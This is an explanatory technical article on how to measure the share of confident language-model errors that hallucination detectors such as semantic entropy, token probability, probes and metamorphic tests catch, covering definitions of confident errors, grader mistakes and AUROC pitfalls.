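# Measuring how many confident errors each hallucination detector catches

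## Confident errors and the detectors that look for them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, assured prose. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and have built many detectors, which are programs that score how likely each answer is to be wrong. Most detectors rely on signs of uncertainty or on inconsistency between repeated answers, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). These signs can reveal an error because a model that lacks the answer tends to guess, and its guesses tend to vary from one attempt to the next.

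A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked which of the widely used structural metals is the lightest. The model answered aluminium, and gave the same answer in all fifteen further attempts with the usual randomness switched on. The correct answer is magnesium, which is about a third less dense. Tan and colleagues found blogs and informal articles that repeat the aluminium claim. These pages may have been in the training data, but the researchers could not check without access to it.

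*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) compares a confident error with an ordinary one. A model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, and it answered baseball each time, but he plays football. When asked three times who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone. Anyone who saw only the model's answers would accept the one about Noto and distrust the ones about the composer.

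A confident error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples or gives a high probability. Tan and colleagues call these errors "self-consistent", Darshan and colleagues call them "Ghost" hallucinations, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls them "stubborn" hallucinations. The exact rule for confidence differs between studies. All the answers that meet a study's rule, both right and wrong, make up its confident subset.

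Confident errors do disproportionate harm because many systems use the model's confidence to decide which answers to let through. They withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that such a system stops an error the model gives a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 but lets through one at 0.95 or above. A detector has to use something other than the model's confidence to catch these high-confidence errors.

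### What each detector reads

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling agreement is how often those answers have the same meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses a simple version. It samples five responses and splits each into separate claims. For each pair of responses, it then computes the share of their claims that appear in both. The hallucination score is one minus the average of those shares.

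Semantic entropy turns the same kind of samples into a measure of spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave the method its best-known form. They draw ten answers and sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other in the light of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes that judgement. With p(c) as the probability of meaning group c, the semantic entropy is

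SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full method computes p(c) from the token probabilities. A simpler "discrete" version, for models that do not expose those probabilities, takes p(c) to be the share of the samples that fall in the group.

Suppose ten samples split into groups of five, three and two. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, and the entropy is their sum, 1.03. If all ten samples had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0.

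The entropy formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not their content, so ten times "aluminium" and ten times "magnesium" both score 0. An alarm threshold above zero passes both answers and a threshold of zero flags every answer, so no threshold separates the two. More samples don't help as long as they keep agreeing. *HalluScan*'s pairwise score has the same problem, since it is also 0 when all the samples agree. A looser definition of a repeated error could include nine-to-one splits, which have an entropy of 0.33 and which a low threshold could catch, but many correct answers may split nine to one as well.

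Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They targeted what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they wrote that the method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. The method can still flag a repeated error by chance if the grouping step makes a mistake. In one of their examples, some samples dated a product launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as two meanings, so a correct answer was rated uncertain.

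Token probability needs no extra samples. The detector combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote into one number. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean, exp((1/T) Σ ln p_t), where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t given the question and everything before it. This average can stay high even when the model is less sure of the token that matters most. In an invented sentence of ten tokens, nine have a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one, "aluminium", has 0.80. The mean is 0.97, which is above a threshold of 0.95.

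Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had already noted, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, that a sentence's probability is a weak signal of truth because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. They also observed that a fact may have many correct phrasings and few incorrect ones, so one wrong wording can be more likely than any single right one. High probability and repetition are different properties, but they tend to go together. In the chat-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested, about two thirds of the high-probability errors came back unchanged on repeated sampling.

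Self-questioning asks a model to judge its own answer. The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They showed a model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability that the model gave to "true", which they named P(True). For the metal question, the prompt would contain "aluminium" and ask whether that answer is true. This could succeed where sampling fails, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one, and Kadavath and colleagues saw signs that larger models improve faster at judging. They also warned that a model may be overconfident about its own samples. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped on short answers in general, but it would help little with a confident error, because all the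 attempts would be "aluminium".

A probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, rather than its output. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, describe it as a small classifier trained on those activations to predict a feature of the text, in this case whether the answer is correct. Azaria and Mitchell built an early probe. They fed a model about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, recorded the activations of a chosen layer, and trained a small neural network on them to tell true sentences from false ones. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training so that it could not rely on subject knowledge.

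They expected a signal because they reasoned that a model needs some information about whether a statement is true to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for instance, a text is likely to call the claim a misconception. The choice of tokens to probe also matters, since Orgad and colleagues found the signal concentrated in those that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe is limited because it needs labelled examples to learn from and can only find a difference that exists. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) caution in *When the Wrong Key Wins* that a confidently reasoned wrong answer may produce internal activity much like that of a right one.

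Relation tests come from software testing, where engineers often have to check a program without knowing the correct output. A program that computes sines should return the same number for x and for π − x, so a mismatch reveals a bug. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. A relation test for a language model changes the question in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then checks for that effect. Suppose a model answers that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal. It should then answer "none" to the question "Which widely used structural metal is lighter than aluminium?" If it answers "magnesium" instead, the two answers contradict each other, and the test can detect this without looking up the correct answer.

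*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the answer instead of the question. Its method, MetaQA, has the model write restatements and negations of its answer, then asks the model to verify each one separately. The model should accept the restatements and reject the negations, and every failure raises the score. In the legal example used to motivate the method, repeated sampling mostly reproduced the same wrong answer, and a detector based on agreement scored it 0.1 on a scale where 1 is most suspect. MetaQA scored it 1.0. Because the example was hand-picked, it shows that MetaQA can catch an error that an agreement-based detector misses, but not how often it does.

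Tong and colleagues use a related test in which they delete part of the question. One question asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, yet the model picks him. They think the record label, which fits both men, outweighs the other clue because it is tied much more strongly to Clapton in the training text. If so, removing the label's name should let the model switch to Stewart. When the first answer was right, removing the phrase it relied on more often leaves the model undecided. A classifier trained on these reactions produces the score.

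Evidence checks compare the answer with documents, either retrieved by a search or supplied by the user. They are the only detectors in this list that use information from outside the model, so only they could in principle catch an error on which the model's answers, probabilities and activations all agree. Their accuracy depends on the documents, and a search for the lightest structural metal might well return the blogs that Tan and colleagues found.

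Which of these detectors could catch a given confident error depends partly on how the error arose. Tong and colleagues distinguish two relevant sources. In one, the model has learned something false, and they judge outside evidence the most direct remedy. In the other, the model has the right knowledge but a phrase in the question pulls it towards a rival answer, and they expect deletion tests to do best. A single detector is therefore unlikely to catch both kinds equally well. The aluminium answer looks like the first kind and the Clapton answer like the second, although the two can overlap and the samples alone are not enough to distinguish them.

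### Recovery

Recovery, the quantity to measure, is the share of confident errors that a detector flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of confident correct answers that the detector flags.

An invented example shows why the usual overall figures cannot stand in for it. Let a model give 10,000 answers, which split as follows.

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Total |
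|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Not confident | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Here 600 of 3,000 errors, or 20%, are confident. This proportion is plausible, since Tan and colleagues found that about a fifth of errors were confident for three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions.

A filter that flags every unconfident answer catches 2,400 of the 3,000 errors. Reporting only that 80% would make it look like a good detector, but its recovery is 0 out of 600 because it flags no confident errors. One in ten of the 6,000 answers it lets through is wrong, and nothing distinguishes those from the correct ones.

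That zero is partly built in, because a detector that measures agreement will fail on errors selected for their agreement. Darshan and colleagues make this point about their own data and therefore treat the raw result as a description, not as independent evidence. The informative figure is how many more errors are caught by adding a detector that uses a different signal. Suppose a second detector flags 150 of the 600 confident errors. Its recovery is 25%, but adding it to the filter raises the share of all errors caught only from 80% to 85%, a gain that is easy to overlook. A third detector might flag the same 2,400 unconfident errors as the filter and no others. It would add nothing to the filter, even though it would easily outscore the second detector if each were tested alone on all 10,000 answers.

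The false-alarm rate is needed because a detector can catch errors by chance. Flagging one confident answer in ten at random would catch, on average, 60 of the 600 errors, a recovery of 10%, but it would also flag 540 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. A detector distinguishes confident errors from correct answers better than chance only if its recovery exceeds its false-alarm rate.

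## Deciding which errors count as confident

Recovery is a share of confident errors, so it depends on which errors a researcher counts as confident. Researchers have used three main rules. The first counts an error as confident when samples agree, the second when token probability is high, and the third when certainty is high on a question that the model can otherwise answer correctly. For the same model, one rule can select several times as many errors as another, and many of the selected errors will differ between the rules.

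### Agreement between samples

Tan and colleagues take the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, and then draw fifteen more answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is. Zero gives the greedy answer, 1 follows the model's own probabilities, and values in between favour the more probable tokens. A wrong greedy answer counts as a confident error only if all sixteen answers mean the same, judged in the same way as for semantic entropy. If even one sample differs in meaning, they call the error inconsistent.

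The number of samples matters because each one gives the model another chance to answer differently. If a model repeats a wrong answer with probability q on each draw, all k draws will repeat it with probability q^k. An error with q = 0.94 passes a five-sample test 73% of the time, a ten-sample test 54% and a fifteen-sample test 40%. An error with q = 0.999 passes a fifteen-sample test more than 98% of the time.

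Tan and colleagues counted confident errors for every number of samples from one to fifteen, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The count falls steeply over the first few samples and settles after about ten. By then most of the errors that the model only favours have dropped out, and those that remain are mostly answers it almost always gives. Liew and colleagues use a looser filter of five samples, which should let through more of the errors that the model only favours. Because sampling is random, a borderline error can count as confident in one run and not in the next.

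The rule covers errors with different causes. Besides the aluminium answer, Tan and colleagues describe a model that was asked which moon appears when the earth is between the moon and the sun. It kept answering "a new moon", but the correct answer is a full moon. They attribute this error to a mix-up between two closely related concepts.

Fifteen samples from one prompt cannot show whether an error would persist if the prompt changed. To test this, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave sixteen models multiple-choice questions in several versions, changing the order of the options or of the worked examples, or paraphrasing the text. For each question, they computed the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same choice, and they call an answer persistent if that probability is at least 0.8. If a model's choices are split between two options,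 it has to pick the same one in about 89% of the versions to reach that threshold, because 0.89² + 0.11² is roughly 0.8.

One of their examples is a medical question about a pregnant woman. Llama 3 8B and its chat-trained version both get the standard form of the question wrong. When the options are reordered, Llama 3 8B changes its answer, but the chat-trained version keeps choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, so only the chat-trained version's error is persistent.

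### Token probability

Huang and colleagues judge confidence from the greedy answer alone. They call it confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95, and they sort all answers into four "gates".

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 0.95 or more | Gate A | Gate B |
| Mean below 0.95 | Gate D | Gate C |

The confident subset consists of Gate A, which holds the confident correct answers, and Gate B, which holds the confident errors. The answers in Gate A are needed to calculate a false-alarm rate. Tan and colleagues describe resampling only for the wrong answers, so the correct answers in their comparisons may include unconfident ones.

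The probability rule does not depend on random sampling, but in one respect it is easier for long answers to meet. A geometric mean of 0.95 over T tokens corresponds to a joint probability of 0.95^T for the whole answer, which is 0.86 for three tokens and 0.57 for eleven. If the model is certain of every other token, the decisive one needs a probability of 0.86 in the three-token answer but only 0.57 in the eleven-token answer.

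Chatty answers often fail the confidence test because a sentence can begin in many ways, and the model spreads its probability over several of them. Huang and colleagues put the probability of words like "The" and "official" at about 0.70 to 0.85. Three such words at 0.8 in an eleven-token answer lower the mean to 0.94, even if every other token, including the name that answers the question, has a probability of 1.

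This problem arose with a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had fine-tuned on example conversations. Its wrong answers averaged 12.5 tokens, against 3.2 for the base model, which had no such training. At a threshold of 0.95, the fine-tuned model appears to make far fewer confident errors, with 13 compared with 186 for the base model. At 0.80 the order reverses, with 1,473 errors for the fine-tuned model and 1,341 for the base model.

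Researchers can reduce the length effect by asking for only the name, as Huang and colleagues do in their main prompts, and by checking that the compared models give answers of similar length. They can also measure only the first token of the answer itself.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) take that second route and add a test of knowledge. They ask the model each question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5, with three worked examples in the prompt. If all six answers match the reference answer exactly, they treat the model as knowing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B passed this test on 66% of TriviaQA questions and on 31% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers, so the exact cut-off makes little difference.

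Next they ask the known questions again with a different opening, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", and collect the wrong answers. Even a request for accuracy can lead to a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

To decide which of these errors are confident, Simhi and colleagues use three measures of certainty. The first is the probability of the first answer token, skipping fillers such as "The answer is". The second is the gap between that token and the runner-up. The third is semantic entropy over ten samples at a temperature of 1. For each measure they fit a threshold to the data instead of fixing it in advance. They choose the value t that minimises

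(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t).

The mix of right and wrong answers affects the fitted threshold. If 950 answers are right and 50 are wrong, a threshold of zero makes only 50 mistakes by this count, so the fitted threshold may be very low and nearly every error may be labeled confident. Simhi and colleagues therefore fit the threshold on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which raises it and makes their estimate of confident errors more conservative.

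By this rule, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions are confident, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, 39.6% are confident by token probability, 42.1% by the gap and 20.0% by semantic entropy. For the chat-trained version on the same questions, semantic entropy gives the highest figure of the three, 31.2%, so there is no fixed conversion from one measure to another.

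Simhi and colleagues tested whether errors land above a confidence threshold merely by chance by comparing the confident errors that different prompts produced. For base Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, with token probability as the measure of confidence, 40.6% of the confident errors found under either of two prompts appeared under both, compared with 13.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors are therefore more stable across prompts than chance would predict, although most of them still change with the prompt.

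The knowledge test excludes the learned falsehoods that the agreement rule was designed to find, since a model that wrongly answers "aluminium" every time fails the test. With a single fixed prompt, no error could meet both rules, because the agreement rule requires every sample to be wrong and the knowledge test requires every sample to be right. An error can meet both only if rewording the prompt changes a reliably right answer into a reliably wrong one.

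### How far probability and agreement overlap

Whether a high-probability error also repeats across samples depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. The wrong answer then has a probability of 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.999 at 0.2. The chance that fifteen samples all give it is 4% at a temperature of 1, 40% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. The 0.95 rule uses the original 0.8, so it excludes this error at every temperature.

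Huang and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 of the errors they had selected by probability. For each, they drew ten new answers at several temperatures and reported how often the same wrong answer persisted.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B, chat-trained | Qwen3-8B, chat-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

The share of errors that repeat is therefore about two thirds only at a temperature near 0.7, a common setting. Samples that differ from the error are seldom correct. The correct answer appeared in 7.1% of Mistral's cases at 0.7 and in 12.4% at 1.0.

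Huang and colleagues describe the persistence figures both as the share of errors that keep coming back and as the share of samples that repeat the error. The first reading is more likely, given the probabilities involved. A three-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a joint probability of at least 0.86, so at a temperature of 1 at least 86% of single samples should reproduce it, far more than 44%. An answer with a joint probability of 0.86 would appear in ten samples in a row only about one time in five, and more probable answers would do so more often, so 44% is plausible as the share of errors that recur in all ten.

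The overlap looks much smaller as a share of the errors chosen by agreement. Tan and colleagues count 21% of the chat-trained Llama-3.1-8B's errors on TriviaQA as confident. Huang and colleagues report 3,702 TriviaQA errors for the same model, and 162 of them (4.4%) reach a mean of 0.95. If both figures held for one set of answers, at most about a fifth of the errors chosen by agreement could also pass the probability rule. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different prompts and graded answers differently. Even so, a detector's recovery on one group is weak evidence about its recovery on the other.

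### How large the group is

Tan and colleagues give the most complete count by model size. The table shows their TriviaQA figures, with the share calculated from the two counts. They excluded cases where the model declined to answer.

| Model | Confident errors | Inconsistent errors | Confident share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 10.8% |
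| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29.0% |

The share of errors that are confident rises with model size in both families, from about 5% to 32% in the Llama models. The number of confident errors, however, peaks at 8 billion parameters for Llama and 7 billion for Qwen. Between the 8B and 70B Llama models, confident errors fall by 21% and inconsistent errors by 54%. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but because inconsistent errors fall faster, a filter based on agreement catches a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

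The entry for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA is uncertain because Tan and colleagues list 4,638 confident errors elsewhere in the same paper, not 6,531, and don't explain the difference. The lower number would put the share at about 14% and remove the peak at 7 billion parameters, but leave the broad trend in place.

Under the probability rule, training after the base stage has a larger effect. A base model has learned only to continue text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and answer in a conversation. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The table gives the counts from their main comparison. The last two columns, calculated from those counts, show how many of the confident answers were wrong.

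| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

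Tuning also increases the number of confident correct answers, but by a much smaller factor. Mistral-7B's rose from 2,378 to 4,133, a factor of 1.7, while its confident errors rose by a factor of 14. A user who trusted only answers with confidence above 0.95 would be wrong at most one time in 25 with the base models, but about one time in four with three of the five tuned models.

Part of the increase comes from the chat format. In a separate comparison of prompts, tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with its usual chat formatting and 864 with a plain question-and-answer prompt, while the base model made 63. Across all three models tested, the tuned versions made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions even with the plain prompt. The prompts were not exactly matched, since the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the plain prompt had none, but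 a gap that large suggests the training itself accounts for much of the increase.

Huang and colleagues also counted confident errors at each stage of one model's training, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B for which the Tülu 3 project had released every intermediate step. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. Answers stayed close to three tokens throughout, so length is unlikely to explain the increase.

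The number of confident errors reported for a single model changes from table to table. Base Mistral-7B has 97 in the main comparison, 63 in the comparison of prompts and in the breakdown by question set, and 186 in the table that follows models through their training. The last figure is for version 0.1 of the model, whereas the main runs list version 0.3. Huang and colleagues do not explain the gap between 97 and 63. The increase from the base model to the finished chat model also varies. For Qwen3-8B, it is 35-fold in the main comparison and tenfold in the comparison of prompts. Every table shows an increase, but anyone quoting a count or a multiple should say which table it comes from.

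A fitted threshold can hide almost all of this rise. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, fitted a threshold of only 0.5 for base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, and about a fifth of the errors on known questions exceeded it. For the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth of the errors had a certainty of 0.9 or higher. The model's certainty in its errors had risen sharply, but a threshold that rises with its general confidence still labels a similar share of them confident. In *HACK*, the share of errors classed as confident by token probability rises only from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA after tuning, and it falls on Natural Questions.

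The percentages from different rules also have different denominators. The 9% to 43% in *HACK* is a share of the errors on questions the model knows, while Tan and colleagues' 5% to 32% is a share of all errors, including those on questions the model has never been able to answer. Errors on known questions are uncommon. When Simhi and colleagues reworded the prompt, base Mistral-7B wrongly answered 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew. If 17.6% of those errors are confident, the confident errors amount to a little under 1% of the known questions.

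The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Ganesh and colleagues compared TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The models scored similarly on both, but most of their errors on TruthfulQA persisted across versions of the prompt, while a much larger share of their errors on Med-HALT changed. Huang and colleagues found that 15% of tuned Mistral-7B's errors on PopQA were confident, compared with 11% on TriviaQA. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, so they were not confined to the most obscure subjects.

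The largest model in any of these counts has 72 billion parameters, and none of the models is among the leading ones of 2026. It is an open question whether the confident share of errors has kept rising beyond that size.

### Choosing a rule

The best starting point for defining a confident error is the filter that the detector is meant to back up. If a system already rejects answers with a low token probability, the errors that matter are those with a probability above its threshold. If it resamples and looks for disagreement, they are the errors on which its samples agree, at the sample count and temperature it uses. For a model that does not expose its token probabilities, agreement between samples may be the only available measure of confidence.

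A knowledge test is worth adding when the aim is to learn what kind of error a detector catches. It separates slips on questions the model can answer from errors on questions it never answers correctly. Discarding the second group would make the test set unrepresentative, because that group contains the learned falsehoods that users are likely to encounter. It is better to keep both groups and report recovery for each.

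A fixed threshold is safer than a fitted one for comparing models, because a fitted threshold can hide the difference in confidence that the comparison is meant to show. Fitted thresholds are more useful for comparing detectors on a single model. Either threshold should apply to correct answers as well as wrong ones. Otherwise, a detector can score well just by distinguishing confident answers from hesitant ones.

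A detector is at a disadvantage when the errors it is tested on were selected by the same signal it uses. Selecting errors by more than one measure reduces this disadvantage. Simhi and colleagues define a strict group of errors that count as confident on all three of their measures and a broad group that count as confident on at least one. If a detector does well on the broad group but badly on the strict one, much of its success may come from errors that a different uncertainty measure would also catch.

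The reversal between 0.95 and 0.80 in the fine-tuned Mistral model shows that no single threshold is reliable. Reporting recovery at means of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 requires no new answers or probabilities. Fifteen stored samples can also be used to report results for five, ten and fifteen samples, and for looser rules such as fourteen matches out of fifteen. Each result should include the exact model version, prompt, temperature, average answer length and number of confident errors. That number can be very small at the strictest settings. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, base Llama-3.1-8B made only 38 confident errors on 22,267 questions, so catching one more would raise a detector's recovery by almost three percentage points.

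## Building the test set and scoring a detector

Once a rule has picked out the confident answers, someone has to grade them, and grading mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary test of hallucination detectors. The invented model from earlier gave 5,400 confident correct answers and 600 confident errors. If the grader marks 2% of the correct answers as errors, 108 false errors join the 600 real ones. A perfect detector flags only the 600 real errors, so its measured recovery is 85% instead of 100%.

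The same grader's mistakes matter little among the unconfident answers. There it marks 32 of 1,600 correct answers as wrong, adding them to 2,400 real errors. False errors make up about 1% of the apparent errors in this subset, compared with 15% in the confident subset, because confident answers are mostly right. Marking wrong answers as correct is a much less serious problem. If the grader does this to 2% of the confident errors, 12 wrong answers are counted with more than 5,000 correct ones, which barely changes the false-alarm rate.

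### Grading the answers

Tan and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to grade the answers. The model is given the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and grades the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It is told to ignore misspelt names but to mark as incorrect any answer that contains a false statement, even a hedged one. The researchers checked 300 grades by hand and disagreed with one. With so few checks, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1.8%, close to the 2% in the example.

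Huang and colleagues match names instead. They strip filler such as "Sure, the answer is" and accept an answer if it matches any name that Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists for the right entity. Two annotators then checked 500 confident errors, 100 for each pair of models, without knowing which model had written them. They confirmed 493, or 98.6%. The other seven included "Woodstock" as Winston Churchill's birthplace, where the reference answer was Blenheim Palace, and an alternative spelling of the poet Kahlil Gibran's name.

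Checking confident errors is more useful than checking answers in general, because it directly measures how many of those errors are really correct answers marked wrong. The result may not apply to models that make few confident errors. Tuned models produced about 95% of the confident errors in the study, so most of the 500 probably came from them. For tuned Mistral-7B, 1.4% of 1,366 errors is about 19 answers, or roughly 0.5% of its confident correct answers. If name matching also wrongly rejects 0.5% of base Llama-3.1-8B's 1,406 confident correct answers, then six or seven of that model's 38 confident errors are false.

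Simhi and colleagues, who require an exact match, checked 40 of the answers that failed and found one that was essentially right. That is 2.5%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%.

Many older evaluations grade answers by text overlap. The most common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If that sequence has L words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, the score is 2L/(a + r). A common rule counts any score below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the reference is "Ennio Morricone". A sentence that contains the full name scores 4/(a + 2), so it passes if it has eleven words but fails if it has twelve. The wrong date "1 October 1989" passes against a reference of "1 October 1998", with a score of 0.67.

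In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L with a language-model grader, GPT-4o mini. Three annotators judged 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The annotators accepted 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong and 26% of those that GPT-4o mini marked wrong. Both percentages would probably be lower in a sample not selected for disagreement.

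The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of grader greatly changed the AUROC of some detectors. For tuned Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a detector based on token probability scored 0.85 when ROUGE-L graded the answers and 0.58 when GPT-4o mini did. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower score; relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%. For tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, that detector's score barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70, but the score of a detector that reads the model's internal activations fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

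Answer length explains part of the problem. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and several detectors rate long answers as more suspect, so the labels and the detectors agree for a reason unrelated to truth. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the content was the same.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that errors in grading pull every detector's result towards 0.5, without favouring any detector, if they are unrelated to the detector's scores. Errors that correlate with the scores can push a detector's result up or down. In their experiments, answer length was a competitive detector under most overlap-based labels but came last when language models did the grading.

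The effect on recovery can be large. Suppose a detector catches 150 of the 600 confident errors, a true recovery of 25%, and flags 3% of the correct answers. If the 108 false errors are a random sample of the correct answers, the detector flags about three of them, and its measured recovery is 153 out of 708, or 22%. If all 108 are long answers and the detector's false alarms fall on long answers, so that it flags all of them, its measured recovery is 258 out of 708, or 36%.

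Random labeling mistakes lower AUROC in the confident subset more than the usual formulas suggest. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that flipping each label with probability p turns an AUROC of A into A(1 − 2p) + p. With 2% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.79. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same average shift for a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the invented subset, where correct answers outnumber errors nine to one, randomly mislabeling 108 correct answers as errors lowers 0.80 to 0.75. Sampling equal numbers of correct answers and errors after grading doesn't help, because the mislabeled answers are already counted among the errors.

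A language-model grader can bias the scores if the same model is also used in a detector. Santilli and colleagues expect the grader and detector to share some mistakes in that case, but they think good graders make too few mistakes for the effect to be large. Tan and colleagues grade with Llama-3.1-70B and also use its activations in one of their detectors. They give the grader the reference answer, which should keep shared mistakes rare, but using a different model as the grader would remove the doubt.

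Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several graders and prompts. They compute AUROC under each and average the results. With one grader, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04 in some tests, and using four roughly halved it. Averaging also makes it harder to inflate a detector's score by choosing a favorable grader. When they chose the most favorable labels for each detector, a detector that uses only the least probable token ranked in the top three half of the time, compared with an eighth of the time when they averaged across graders.

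A bad grader can look like a detector that doesn't work, since both produce an AUROC near 0.5. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) ran four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models. AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only from 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where a word-overlap rule graded the answers. They attribute the low scores to this rule, which marked about 60% of the answers correct, when published results for such models are below 30%.

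The labels were probably bad, but they may not fully explain the failure. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA persist when the prompt changes, so detectors that look for disagreement or low probability might do badly there even with perfect labels. Regrading the same answers would show how much of the failure the grader caused.

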